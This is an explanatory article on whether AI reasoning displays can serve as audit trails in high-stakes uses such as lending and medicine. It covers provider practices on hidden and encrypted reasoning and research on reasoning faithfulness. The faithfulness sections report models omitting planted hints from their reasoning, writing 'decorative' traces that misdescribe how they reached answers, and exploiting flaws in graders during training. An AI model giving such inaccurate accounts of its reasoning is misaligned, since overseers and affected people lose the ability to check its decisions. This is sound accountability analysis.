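# AI reasoning displays as audit trails: what to require in high-stakes products

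## What is a reasoning display, and what would make it an audit trail?

A reasoning display is whatever an AI product shows its user as the system's reasoning. Products built on language models, the programs behind chatbots and many workplace assistants, often show an answer along with a passage that reads like someone working towards it. The passage may appear while the user waits, or be collapsed under a heading such as "Thinking". Its accuracy matters more in a high-stakes product, meaning one whose errors can seriously harm health, safety, livelihood or rights, because people may want to treat the passage as evidence. A loan officer might read it before turning an applicant down, and an investigator might read it a year later, after a complaint.

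In a hypothetical case, a bank gives its loan officers an assistant built on a language model bought from another company. A customer applies to borrow 12,000 euros. The assistant recommends refusal, and its reasoning display gives a short employment history as the reason. The company that developed and sells the model is the *provider*, the bank that uses it in its own work is the *deployer*, and the customer is the *affected person*. Whether anyone can check the refusal by reading that reason depends on where the reason came from and what other records the bank kept.

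### Why models write before they answer

A language model extends text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, software picks one, and the calculation runs again with that token added. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that one round differs from the next only by that added token. Each round allows a limited number of sequential steps, so a longer calculation has to run over several rounds and pass through the text between them.

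*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out that 5² + 12² = 169 and that √169 = 13, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. The 13 wasn't in the question, but once the model has written it down, it can use it in later rounds. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as a form of working memory, which current models must use once a task is hard enough.

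The text a model generates while working on a task, before its answer, is its *reasoning trace*. Researchers also call it the chain of thought. It may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Little about it is technically special. The model emits a marker followed by ordinary prose, which software routes into a separate stream (Ronacher, 2026, *What Is Reasoning*).

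A user can get a trace by asking a model to work step by step. Developers now also train models to produce traces, and the training method affects what a trace can prove. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of one such model, describes two equally weighted rewards used to train an early version. One was for a correct final answer, which a program checked on mathematics problems. The other was for putting the reasoning between designated markers. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning steps were correct. The developers chose not to have another model grade the steps because models in training learn to exploit flaws in such graders.

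This kind of training favours whatever text tends to come before right answers. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee anything about the trace itself, and they object to the phrase "reasoning trace". They also note that readability is partly a design choice, since DeepSeek trained the released version further to reduce its mixing of English and Chinese.

*Faithfulness* is the extent to which stated reasoning gives the factors that actually produced the answer. Experiments have found enough failures that nobody should take it for granted, but many researchers do. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and estimate that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. They checked the medical papers more closely and found that 14 of 35 did so.

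### What the display may contain

The simplest design shows the trace on the screen, so the reader sees the same words that fed into the answer, but the trace can be long. DeepSeek's R1 provides its full trace, and Kambhampati and colleagues observe that it often runs for pages even on simple problems.

Other products replace the trace with a *reasoning summary*, a shorter text made from it, often by a second model. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, describes this arrangement, in which no setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers a summary on request. Its guide includes an example summary for a question about the capital of France. According to that summary, the model treated the answer as a well-known fact, considered adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is famous, and decided to answer directly. A reader who has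 only the summary cannot check whether the trace contained that deliberation.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is an account of an answer that is produced after the answer itself. If the loan officer types "why did you recommend refusal?", the assistant generates new text, which cannot have contributed to the recommendation because the recommendation already existed. Statistical methods can also produce such explanations. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes many slight changes to the applicant's details, collects the system's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. The formula is a separate model that approximates how the system behaves for applicants close to this one.

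Finally, a display may list steps, such as fetching the credit file, searching the lending policy and returning a recommendation. Such a list can come from an *event log*, a time-stamped record, made automatically, of what a system received, did and returned. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish requests to outside software from the trace because the requests have a meaning outside the model. For example, a database's own records can show whether it received a query. The trace alone can't show that a step happened, because a model can generate "I have checked the credit file" without having checked it.

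One panel can mix all of these. The line about employment could be a sentence from the trace, another model's summary of forty sentences, or a reply written afterwards, and it would look the same on the screen. The three differ a good deal as evidence, because only the sentence from the trace was certainly part of the text the model computed its answer from. Even then, its presence does not prove that it affected the answer.

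### What an audit trail lets someone do

An *audit trail* is a protected, time-ordered record from which an independent person can reconstruct and check what happened. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* simply as a chronological record of system activities. One of its definitions of *audit trail* also requires the record to be enough to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from start to result. A log therefore fails as an audit trail if it lacks records needed for that reconstruction.

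For language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the record should reveal tampering and link technical events to the people who approved them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a customer follows mortgage guidance from a bank's assistant, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use that day, which instructions and settings were active, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. According to the paper, many organisations have these facts scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

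A reasoning display could provide hardly any of this. A model generates its trace from the text in its context, which does not normally include the bank's approvals or update history. Reading the display more carefully will not provide *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was functioning.

The bank can put the trace into its audit trail. A trace stored when it was generated and protected from editing is good evidence that the system generated those words on that occasion, but it does not establish that the words are true. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that no procedure that reads only a record can distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. Establishing that a record is true requires something outside it, either an inspection of the items it cites or a second record kept by a party the decision-maker does not control.

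### What happened, what caused it, and was it acceptable?

If the bank kept a perfect audit trail, an auditor could establish which version of the model received which file, and that it recommended refusal. The auditor still could not tell from the trail what caused the recommendation, because a loan file holds income, debts and an address as well as employment dates, and a list of inputs does not show which of them affected the result.

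For some systems the gap is small. Tajouri and colleagues give a toy credit score:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

The bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Here the formula is the computation, so anyone with the inputs can work out what each one contributed. A language model has no formula that a person could read this way. One direct approach is a *counterfactual test*, in which an auditor changes one input, runs the system again and sees whether the answer changes. The auditor would lengthen the customer's employment history, leave everything else alone, and repeat the run several times, since the model usually chooses each token partly by chance. The test needs the log too, because if the provider has replaced the model since the refusal, a rerun examines a different system.

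Barez and colleagues count a causal explanation as faithful only if the stated steps bear on the answer, the answer depends on them, and no critical factor is missing. They also include soundness, meaning that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, but apply it less strictly because a model can itself reason badly. If the assistant's recommendation stays the same when someone replaces the line about employment with its opposite, the recommendation did not depend on that line. If the customer's address also affected the recommendation and the display omits it, the display is incomplete, even if the line about employment is accurate.

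Now suppose the tests show that the short employment history did produce the refusal. The customer may object that a bank should not refuse people for having changed jobs. The customer is then asking for a justification, an argument that the decision was acceptable. In a similar example from Tajouri and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that their income fell below the threshold for safe repayment. The applicant can understand this and still dispute the threshold. To answer the objection, the bank would have to explain the credit policy behind the threshold and the rules and statistics on which that policy rests. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a narrower definition, in which a justification answers why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. That may be most of what people want to know about a medical recommendation, but it is only part of what they want to know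 about a loan decision, because a bank can predict default accurately on grounds that the law forbids.

A sound justification does not show what caused a decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification is not necessarily meant to explain how the decision was actually made. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent district and defends this as support for the local economy. The defence may sound respectable even though the filter excludes poorer or minority applicants. Something similar could happen at the bank without anyone intending it. The customer's debts might justify refusal under any sensible policy, even though the model based the refusal on the address.

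Legal writers often distinguish explanation from justification differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. This suits a judge, whose stated reasons ought to be the grounds of the ruling. But a language model's justification can be completely unrelated to how it reached its answer, since the model can generate a persuasive one for either outcome.

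In simple cases, one record serves every purpose. If a fixed rule bars loans to anyone under 18, the applicant's date of birth and the version of the rule show what happened and why, and few people would contest the rule. Brandes excludes such cases from the subject because applying a rule mechanically involves no real decision, so an event log is enough. Brandes asks that a record be true and usable, but not that the decision be right. If the bank refused the loan wrongly, a reviewer would discover the mistake from a good record of the refusal.

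### Who reads it

The loan officer reads the display first and has the least time. The display helps if it gives the officer a way to test the recommendation before acting on it, such as a pointer to the document the employment dates came from. A fluent paragraph without such a pointer gives the officer nothing to check.

The customer sees the outcome later, from outside the process. Tajouri and colleagues suggest that a lay reader gains more from learning that another 100 euros of monthly income would secure the loan than from a list of weights. That helps a customer who wants to reapply, but Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system.

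The bank's auditor has a different job, because a fault may show only across many cases. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system investigates delayed follow-up care after clinicians began using an assistant to draft their notes. Its reviewers need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits, which no single display could show. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) likewise calls for records that support review of individual decisions and of the whole process. A regulator needs much the same material, but the provider and the deployer each hold part of it, and the regulator cannot simply take either company's word for what its records contain.

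For a court, the date of a reason can matter as much as its content. Brandes recalls that in 2020 the US Supreme Court reviewed a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency could elaborate on those grounds later but could not add new ones. That rule binds US public bodies and would not govern the bank, but the concern behind it still applies, because a reader cannot tell a reason written long afterwards from a rationalisation. If the assistant writes a new explanation each time someone opens the customer's file, the bank will have no reasons that date from the day of the refusal.

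## What do current products show, and who keeps the full reasoning?

The reasoning trace dates from the day of the refusal, unlike an explanation written later. But a bank that buys its model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will normally never read the trace. All three companies generate it on their own servers and send back the answer with, at most, a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that the bank can store but not open.

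Most deployers reach these models through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider and receive replies. Suppose the lending assistant uses one to send the provider the customer's application, the credit file and the bank's lending policy. The model works through them in forty sentences and recommends refusal. Those sentences then go through several stages before anything reaches the loan officer's screen or the bank's archive, and information can be lost at each stage.

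### From the trace to the screen

Information is first lost when the reasoning is summarised. Anthropic uses a second model to write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so it can't correct it. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the "key ideas" of the reasoning. But if the trace mentions the customer's address in one sentence out of forty, the summary may omit it, and the officer wouldn't know that anything was missing. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared hidden traces with the displayed summaries and found that the traces were about five times longer, and that one model stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of 18 traces.

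Summaries from different months may not be comparable either. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, sells access to Anthropic's models, and its *Extended thinking* warns that the summarising model's prompt may change. Two similar loan files could then have different summaries because someone had changed the prompt.

The bank gets a summary only if its software has the right setting. The developer guides from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose guide is *Gemini thinking*, describe similar arrangements:

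| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by default | The answer and, on newer models, an empty reasoning field | The answer, without a summary | The answer, without a summary |
| Available on request | A summary | A summary, though OpenAI may first verify the organisation | A summary, which may be empty |
| Form of the full reasoning | An encrypted copy in each reasoning block | An encrypted copy, if OpenAI is not storing the response | An encrypted "representation" in each reasoning step |

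Customers pay for the hidden reasoning whether or not they ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) includes an example in which the model produced 148 tokens when asked for a joke. Of these, 128 were reasoning tokens, and the summary field was empty because the request had not asked for a summary.

OpenAI's API doesn't always return a reasoning summary when a developer requests one. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one developer cited a response with 12 empty summaries. Another found that OpenAI's o3 model stopped returning summaries when it used web search, and that GPT-5 returned only about half of them. A reply giving OpenAI's internal position called the o3 omissions "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when a request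 includes tools (outside software the model can call). A lending assistant that fetches credit files would be using tools. According to a later reply, the newer GPT-5.2 is usually more reliable, but occasional blanks are still expected.

Similar complaints have continued. JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one of OpenAI's summary settings had stopped working, and a Google customer reported in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that requests which had previously returned summaries no longer did. These are individual reports, and they give no failure rate for any product. They still matter for record-keeping, because a blank field is ambiguous. The bank's software may not have requested a summary, the model may have reasoned too briefly to need one, or the summariser may have failed. All three providers report how many tokens the model used for reasoning,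 so an auditor who sees a count of 3,000 beside a blank summary can at least tell that there was reasoning to summarise.

The bank's own software has final control over how much of the summary the officer sees. It can show the whole summary, collapse it under a heading or leave it out. Some of Anthropic's models also write progress updates between tool calls, which are short notes for the person watching. If the bank has switched on summaries, Anthropic returns these updates in the same kind of block as summaries of the reasoning, with nothing to tell them apart. The bank's software could therefore lead an officer to mistake an update for a summary of the model's reasoning.

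### What reaches the bank's disk

The encrypted block seems to contain the reasoning that an audit trail would otherwise lack. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why providers send it. A provider's server does not always keep a conversation between requests, so the customer's software stores the history and sends it back each time. Encryption lets the provider include the model's reasoning in that history without letting the customer read or alter it. When the block comes back, the server decrypts it and the model continues from there.

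Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves a log of each session on the user's computer. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, Patrick McCanna describes opening those logs in June 2026 to inspect the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The signature field contains the encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic keeps the key. Claude Code can display some reasoning on screen, but that is a summary. McCanna thought this "worth knowing before you promise anyone an audit trail".

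McCanna's check was one person's test of one product, but it agrees with Anthropic's description of its API, in which newer models return an empty text field and a full signature by default. McCanna could still log the assistant's inputs, outputs and actions. Anthropic stores the rest of a Claude Code session in plaintext on the user's machine, so the reasoning is the part a reader cannot recover from the file.

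Some customers have a *zero data retention* arrangement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing. For these customers, OpenAI decrypts the block in memory, uses it and discards it without writing anything to disk. The bank may then hold the only lasting copy of the trace, in an encrypted form it cannot read.

A sealed copy could have some value as evidence if the provider agreed to open it for an investigator. Anthropic's server can verify that its model generated a block, and Green found that the server rejected any block that had been tampered with. But Anthropic describes the block only as something to send back with a later request, and tells customers not to interpret it. The bank may lose even that use when it changes models. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and the related, limited-access Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's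 API drops old reasoning when a customer moves to a different model family.

The bank's files may not last either, because Claude Code deletes session files after a clean-up period that administrators can set. A bank that builds its own assistant can avoid this loss by choosing how long to keep its logs.

### How long the provider keeps its copy

If the bank lost the readable text or never received it, the only other place to look is the provider's servers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep prompts or outputs from its API by default. Its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, are exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping them longer. The stated reason is that some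 misuse can be detected only across many requests. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a session, the company may keep that session's inputs and outputs for up to two years.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. By default, it also stores responses made through its Responses API for at least 30 days, including the reasoning in a form that later requests can use but the customer cannot read. Customers need approval for zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing. Google's guide describes a mode in which Google's server manages the conversation, including the encrypted reasoning, but gives no retention period.

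Thirty days of retention may be enough for a provider looking for abuse, but the loan customer can easily need longer to receive the refusal, complain to the bank, wait for a reply and perhaps go to a regulator. Zero data retention makes this problem worse, although a bank may have good privacy reasons for choosing it. Anthropic is introducing an option for customers to keep the data retained for safety monitoring in cloud storage they control. That would change who holds the data, but it isn't an offer to decrypt the reasoning.

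Some workplace products leave much longer records. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation's compliance staff retrieve records of how employees use Anthropic's products, and *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists audits as one purpose. Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on users' machines for six years by default. According to the service's Chinese-language FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*, the records include replies, tool calls and their results. The API doesn't cover Claude Code sessions that sign in with an API key or run through another company's cloud, so two employees could use the same assistant for the same work and leave quite different records.

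### Can the bank obtain the full text?

In a 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning "in rare cases" to contact its sales team, and Amazon's guide directs them to their account team. McCanna understood in June 2026 that the full output required an enterprise agreement. Anthropic has since rewritten the page McCanna cited, *Extended thinking*, and neither that page nor the main guide now mentions contacting sales. The company may still agree to such requests privately. The guides from OpenAI and Google offer only summaries. A bank that needs traces should negotiate access before signing a contract, because it has no published offer to rely on afterwards.

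The alternative is an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the numerical parameters so that others can run it on their own machines. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that offer the model through one common type of API to return the raw trace unless the request excludes it. The same page notes that OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer the raw trace.

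If the bank ran gpt-oss itself, it could save all forty sentences on the day of the refusal. It would have to do so deliberately, because OpenAI instructs developers to drop earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given its final answer. Software that follows this instruction and keeps only the running conversation will lose the trace. If the bank rented the model from a hosting company instead, its ability to save the trace would also depend on that company's settings.

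If the bank runs the model itself, it can also keep the exact parameters for an auditor's later counterfactual test. With a hosted model, it can rerun the case only while the provider still offers that version. However, running the model itself is more work for the bank, which may also have to accept a weaker model. McCanna ends by wishing that open models would improve faster.

### Why providers withhold the trace

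Competition is one reason providers withhold full reasoning. *Distillation* means training a model on another model's output, and a competitor's model trained on detailed traces can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. OpenAI cites "safeguards against distillation" to explain why its API removes even encrypted reasoning when a customer switches organisations or moves to a less capable model. Anthropic gives a vaguer reason, "preventing misuse". Several of its newer models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning extraction".

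Providers also worry about what a trace may contain. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it showed reasoning only in summary "for safety", without elaborating. Green thinks the hidden text could include sensitive information that a model would not otherwise share. Anthropic sometimes redacts parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, returning a block with encrypted data and no readable text.

The third reason is readability. Ronacher observes that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and thinks this is probably a good reason to separate them from what users normally see. That is a fair argument for giving a loan officer a summary, but not for withholding the original from the bank's auditor, who could search even a long trace for the word "address". The concerns about copying and unsafe content are stronger, but they apply more to general release than to confidential inspection.

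The bank still has to answer the complaint with the records it holds. A year after the refusal, those might be the application, the recommendation, a paragraph about short employment history and an encrypted block. The investigator asks whether the model also considered the customer's address. The full trace would show whether the address came up, though it might not settle what influenced the recommendation. But the bank has never been able to read the trace. It can offer only the paragraph, which is a summary written by a model the bank did not choose.

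## Does displayed reasoning show what produced the answer?

Even if the bank had saved all forty sentences of the trace and none mentioned the customer's address, the address could still have counted against the customer. Researchers have tested many models for such omissions and found them often in some experiments and almost never in others. The reasons for that difference are more useful to an auditor than any single score.

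### Four criteria and two routes

Suppose the trace reads, "The customer has been in the same job for seven months. The lending policy treats anything under a year as high risk. The bank should therefore refuse." Under Barez and colleagues' four criteria, this trace is faithful if its steps bear on the answer (*causal relevance*), the answer depends on them (*causal dependence*), no critical factor is missing (*completeness*) and, less strictly, the reasoning is sound (*soundness*).

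Barez and colleagues illustrate a failure of causal dependence by adding a false hint to their triangle problem: "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may write out the usual steps, copy 32 as its answer and never mention the hint.

A trace can be complete without recording every internal calculation, and it can be faithful even if the reasoning it reports is unsound. An accurate report of bad reasoning is useful to an auditor, because an unlawful reason is easiest to find when it appears explicitly in the trace.

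A trace can fail these criteria because the model computes its answer from the prompt as well as from the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes. Information can pass from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, or it can go straight from P to A. If reasoning is faithful, everything that matters to the answer takes the route through C. They express this as three conditions:

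H(A | C) is low

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

A depends causally on C

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the first condition (*sufficiency*) means that someone who knew only the trace could predict the answer. I stands for mutual information, so the second condition, their version of completeness, means that once someone knows the trace, the prompt gives them almost no further information about the answer. The third (*necessity*) means that changing the trace would change the answer.

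The loan trace probably meets the first condition, because anyone reading it would expect a refusal. It could still fail the second if applicants with similar traces received different recommendations depending on where they lived, because the address would then be influencing the answer directly rather than through the trace. Stored transcripts aren't enough to check the third condition, because someone has to alter the trace and run the model again.

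Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model's explanation of simple arithmetic didn't match how it computed the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers examining its internal activity found one process that estimated the size of the sum alongside others that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

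### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a factor whose influence the researcher can measure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the answer and checks whether the trace acknowledges it. The score is a simple fraction:

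faithfulness rate = cases where the hint changed the answer and the trace mentions the hint ÷ all cases where the hint changed the answer

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models acknowledge an answer planted in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, when the models used the planted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In most of these cases, the trace argued for the planted answer without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

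Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Scores ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an overall rate of 69.7%. Larger models did not do reliably better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint in the prompt | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
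|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Question metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints that suggested rule-breaking more often than hints that applied social pressure. This is a problem for the bank because a loan officer who types "I'm inclined to refuse this one, do you agree?" is giving the model a hint much like the professor's opinion, and the trace may well not mention it.

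These figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young scored DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8% for faithfulness, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure for a model of the same name, but Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring rules differed, and the hosted model may have changed.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. It found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. A user who sees only the explanation in the answer may therefore miss an influence that appears in the trace, and a summary of the trace could omit it too.

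A low score on this test is good evidence that traces leave things out, but a high score is weaker evidence that they show what produced the answer. As Barez and colleagues point out, a trace can mention the hint and still include steps that had no effect, or omit some other factor that nobody thought to plant. For example, the customer's address was in the loan file from the start, so someone would have to run the model without it to get a baseline.

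### Editing the trace

In a second test, the researcher keeps the question, deletes or alters a step in the trace, and has the model continue from the edited version. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that step. In one example from Barez and colleagues, researchers removed the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

Both outcomes are hard to interpret. An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would normally write, so a changed answer may only mean that the edit disrupted the model. If the answer stays the same, the edited step may still have contributed to the original answer, because models often have several internal routes to the same result, and when researchers block one, another can take over.

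Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied this test to medicine in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions, cutting traces short, deleting steps, swapping decisive words and changing the order. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. In a separate comparison, nine open-weight models did no better when asked to reason step by step than when asked to answer directly.

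The models could still see the question after each edit, so they could have answered it again. Accuracy is also an average, and can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. But together with the comparison against direct answering, the result suggests that the written reasoning had little effect on the answers to these questions. Xu and colleagues call such traces "decorative", meaning that they do not drive the answer. They distinguish this from a trace that misdescribes what did drive the answer, and accept that a decorative trace might still help a doctor check a diagnosis.

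### Changing the case

Counterfactual tests, which change the input, suit an outside auditor because the auditor only needs to be able to rerun the system. If the trace is available, the auditor can also check whether it reflects the change.

Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug, and its trace still discussed acute mountain sickness. They made similar edits to patients' age and sex, the severity of conditions, and whether a symptom was present. In 72.9% of cases, averaged over 11 open-weight models, the answer stayed the same and the trace did not mention the new detail.

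Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers were mostly not mistakes. Worryingly, though, the trace a doctor would read often described a slightly different patient from the one in the edited question. The researchers counted a change as registered if the trace contained the new word, which could miss a paraphrase, but a second model judging by meaning gave a similar figure, 74.3%.

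Most of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied a good deal. The rate was 50.9% for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it stored only their answers, so it has no comparable figure for them.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested larger commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 medical exam questions and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a quotation from the question. Then they blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

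The other 90% of steps may still have helped produce the answer. An exam question often contains several signs of the same disease, so removing one may leave enough to support the same diagnosis. The researchers treat the figure as a lower bound on how much the steps mattered, because they removed only one at a time.

The hint test is harder to dismiss. When the prompt included "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and B was wrong, the models gave the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The models wrote these explanations on request as part of the reply, and their hidden traces may have acknowledged the hint more often. But a doctor using one of these products would read the explanation in the reply, not the hidden trace.

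Barez and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 lost as much as 36% of their accuracy when the correct option was always in the same position, and that the models never mentioned this pattern. Afolabi and colleagues later tested a version of this and found almost no effect. A bank or hospital therefore can't rely on tests of other models to determine whether its own model has the same faults.

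We can learn little from any of this about reasoning over real patient records. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed the tools for scoring clinical reasoning and found that they covered faithfulness least well. It identified one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, which used multiple-choice questions.

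Medical researchers have relied on models' displayed reasoning more than most. Barez and colleagues found that 21.7% of 1,000 papers, and 14 of 35 medical papers, depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer. In 18.6% of the 1,000 papers, the method depended on this, for example by diagnosing a model's errors from its reasoning, and in 3.1% a safety argument did. Another 15.2% only presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation. The share that depended on the reasoning being a true account showed no decline between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

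The survey is a rough guide because GPT-4o, which sorted the papers, saw only excerpts, and some of the high-stakes groups were small. Law and finance had 13 papers, three of which relied on the trace. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the overall figure at 24.4% and the medical figure at 16 of 42. Both versions support the conclusion that a substantial minority of researchers treat it as settled that displayed reasoning shows what produced the answer, although experiments have called this into question.

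### Looking inside the model

Anyone who has a model's parameters can examine its internal activity as well as its text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used this access to study when a model settles on its answer. They divided each trace into steps and, at the end of each step, converted the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next word, roughly as if the model had to answer immediately. If the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet.

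The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine open-weight models and seven sets of problems. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the probability had already stabilised, but the model went on producing text that would make a reader think it was still weighing the options. Replacing that text with other material barely changed accuracy.

The method shows roughly when an answer became fixed, but not which facts determined it. It tracks the probability of an answer already known to be correct. A loan recommendation has no known correct answer, so an auditor would have to adapt the method to track the probability of the recommendation the model eventually gave.

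Jia and colleagues tried to measure directly how much a model's answer depends on the prompt and how much on the trace. They blocked the model from using either the prompt or the trace while it produced its answer, and recorded how far the answer's probabilities moved. They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each part of the text. They checked both methods against a hint test in which one model's traces acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and another's 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the hint test, but one of the blocking measures reversed that order.

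These methods are promising for research, but I would not ask a bank to base a defence on them or an investigator to base a finding on them. Barez and colleagues describe the more precise techniques as resource-intensive and hard to apply to large models, while the less demanding ones give only coarse or correlational results. A bank that rents its model can't use them anyway, because it doesn't have the parameters.

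### Do the scores measure the model or the scorer?

Whether a trace "acknowledges" a hint is a matter of judgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The same search, followed by a panel of three language models for the unclear cases, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, applying a stricter standard, gave 69.7%.

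The gap was far wider for some hints. For the professor's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. In Young's example of the kind of trace they disagree on, the model writes that the professor suggested B, says it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and reports that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the trace mentions the professor. Claude counts it as unfaithful because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental, although the answer had changed to match it.

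The choice of scorer also changed the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh when Claude was the scorer. A supplier could truthfully advertise either result. Young had no human judgements to compare the three scorers with, and declined to call any of them correct.

The looser standard can be useful to an investigator, because any mention of the professor in a trace is something to follow up, even if the trace understates the influence. But a bank that wants to tell a customer why it refused a loan needs the stricter standard, because its explanation is a claim about what the decision depended on.

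A more basic objection is that hint tests count some incomplete traces as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace can leave out the hint and still reflect reasoning that contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that the tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Both points seem right to me, but they matter for different uses. An incomplete trace may help a doctor who wants ideas to check, but it won't help a customer who suspects that the missing factor decided the outcome.

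### When the model needs the trace

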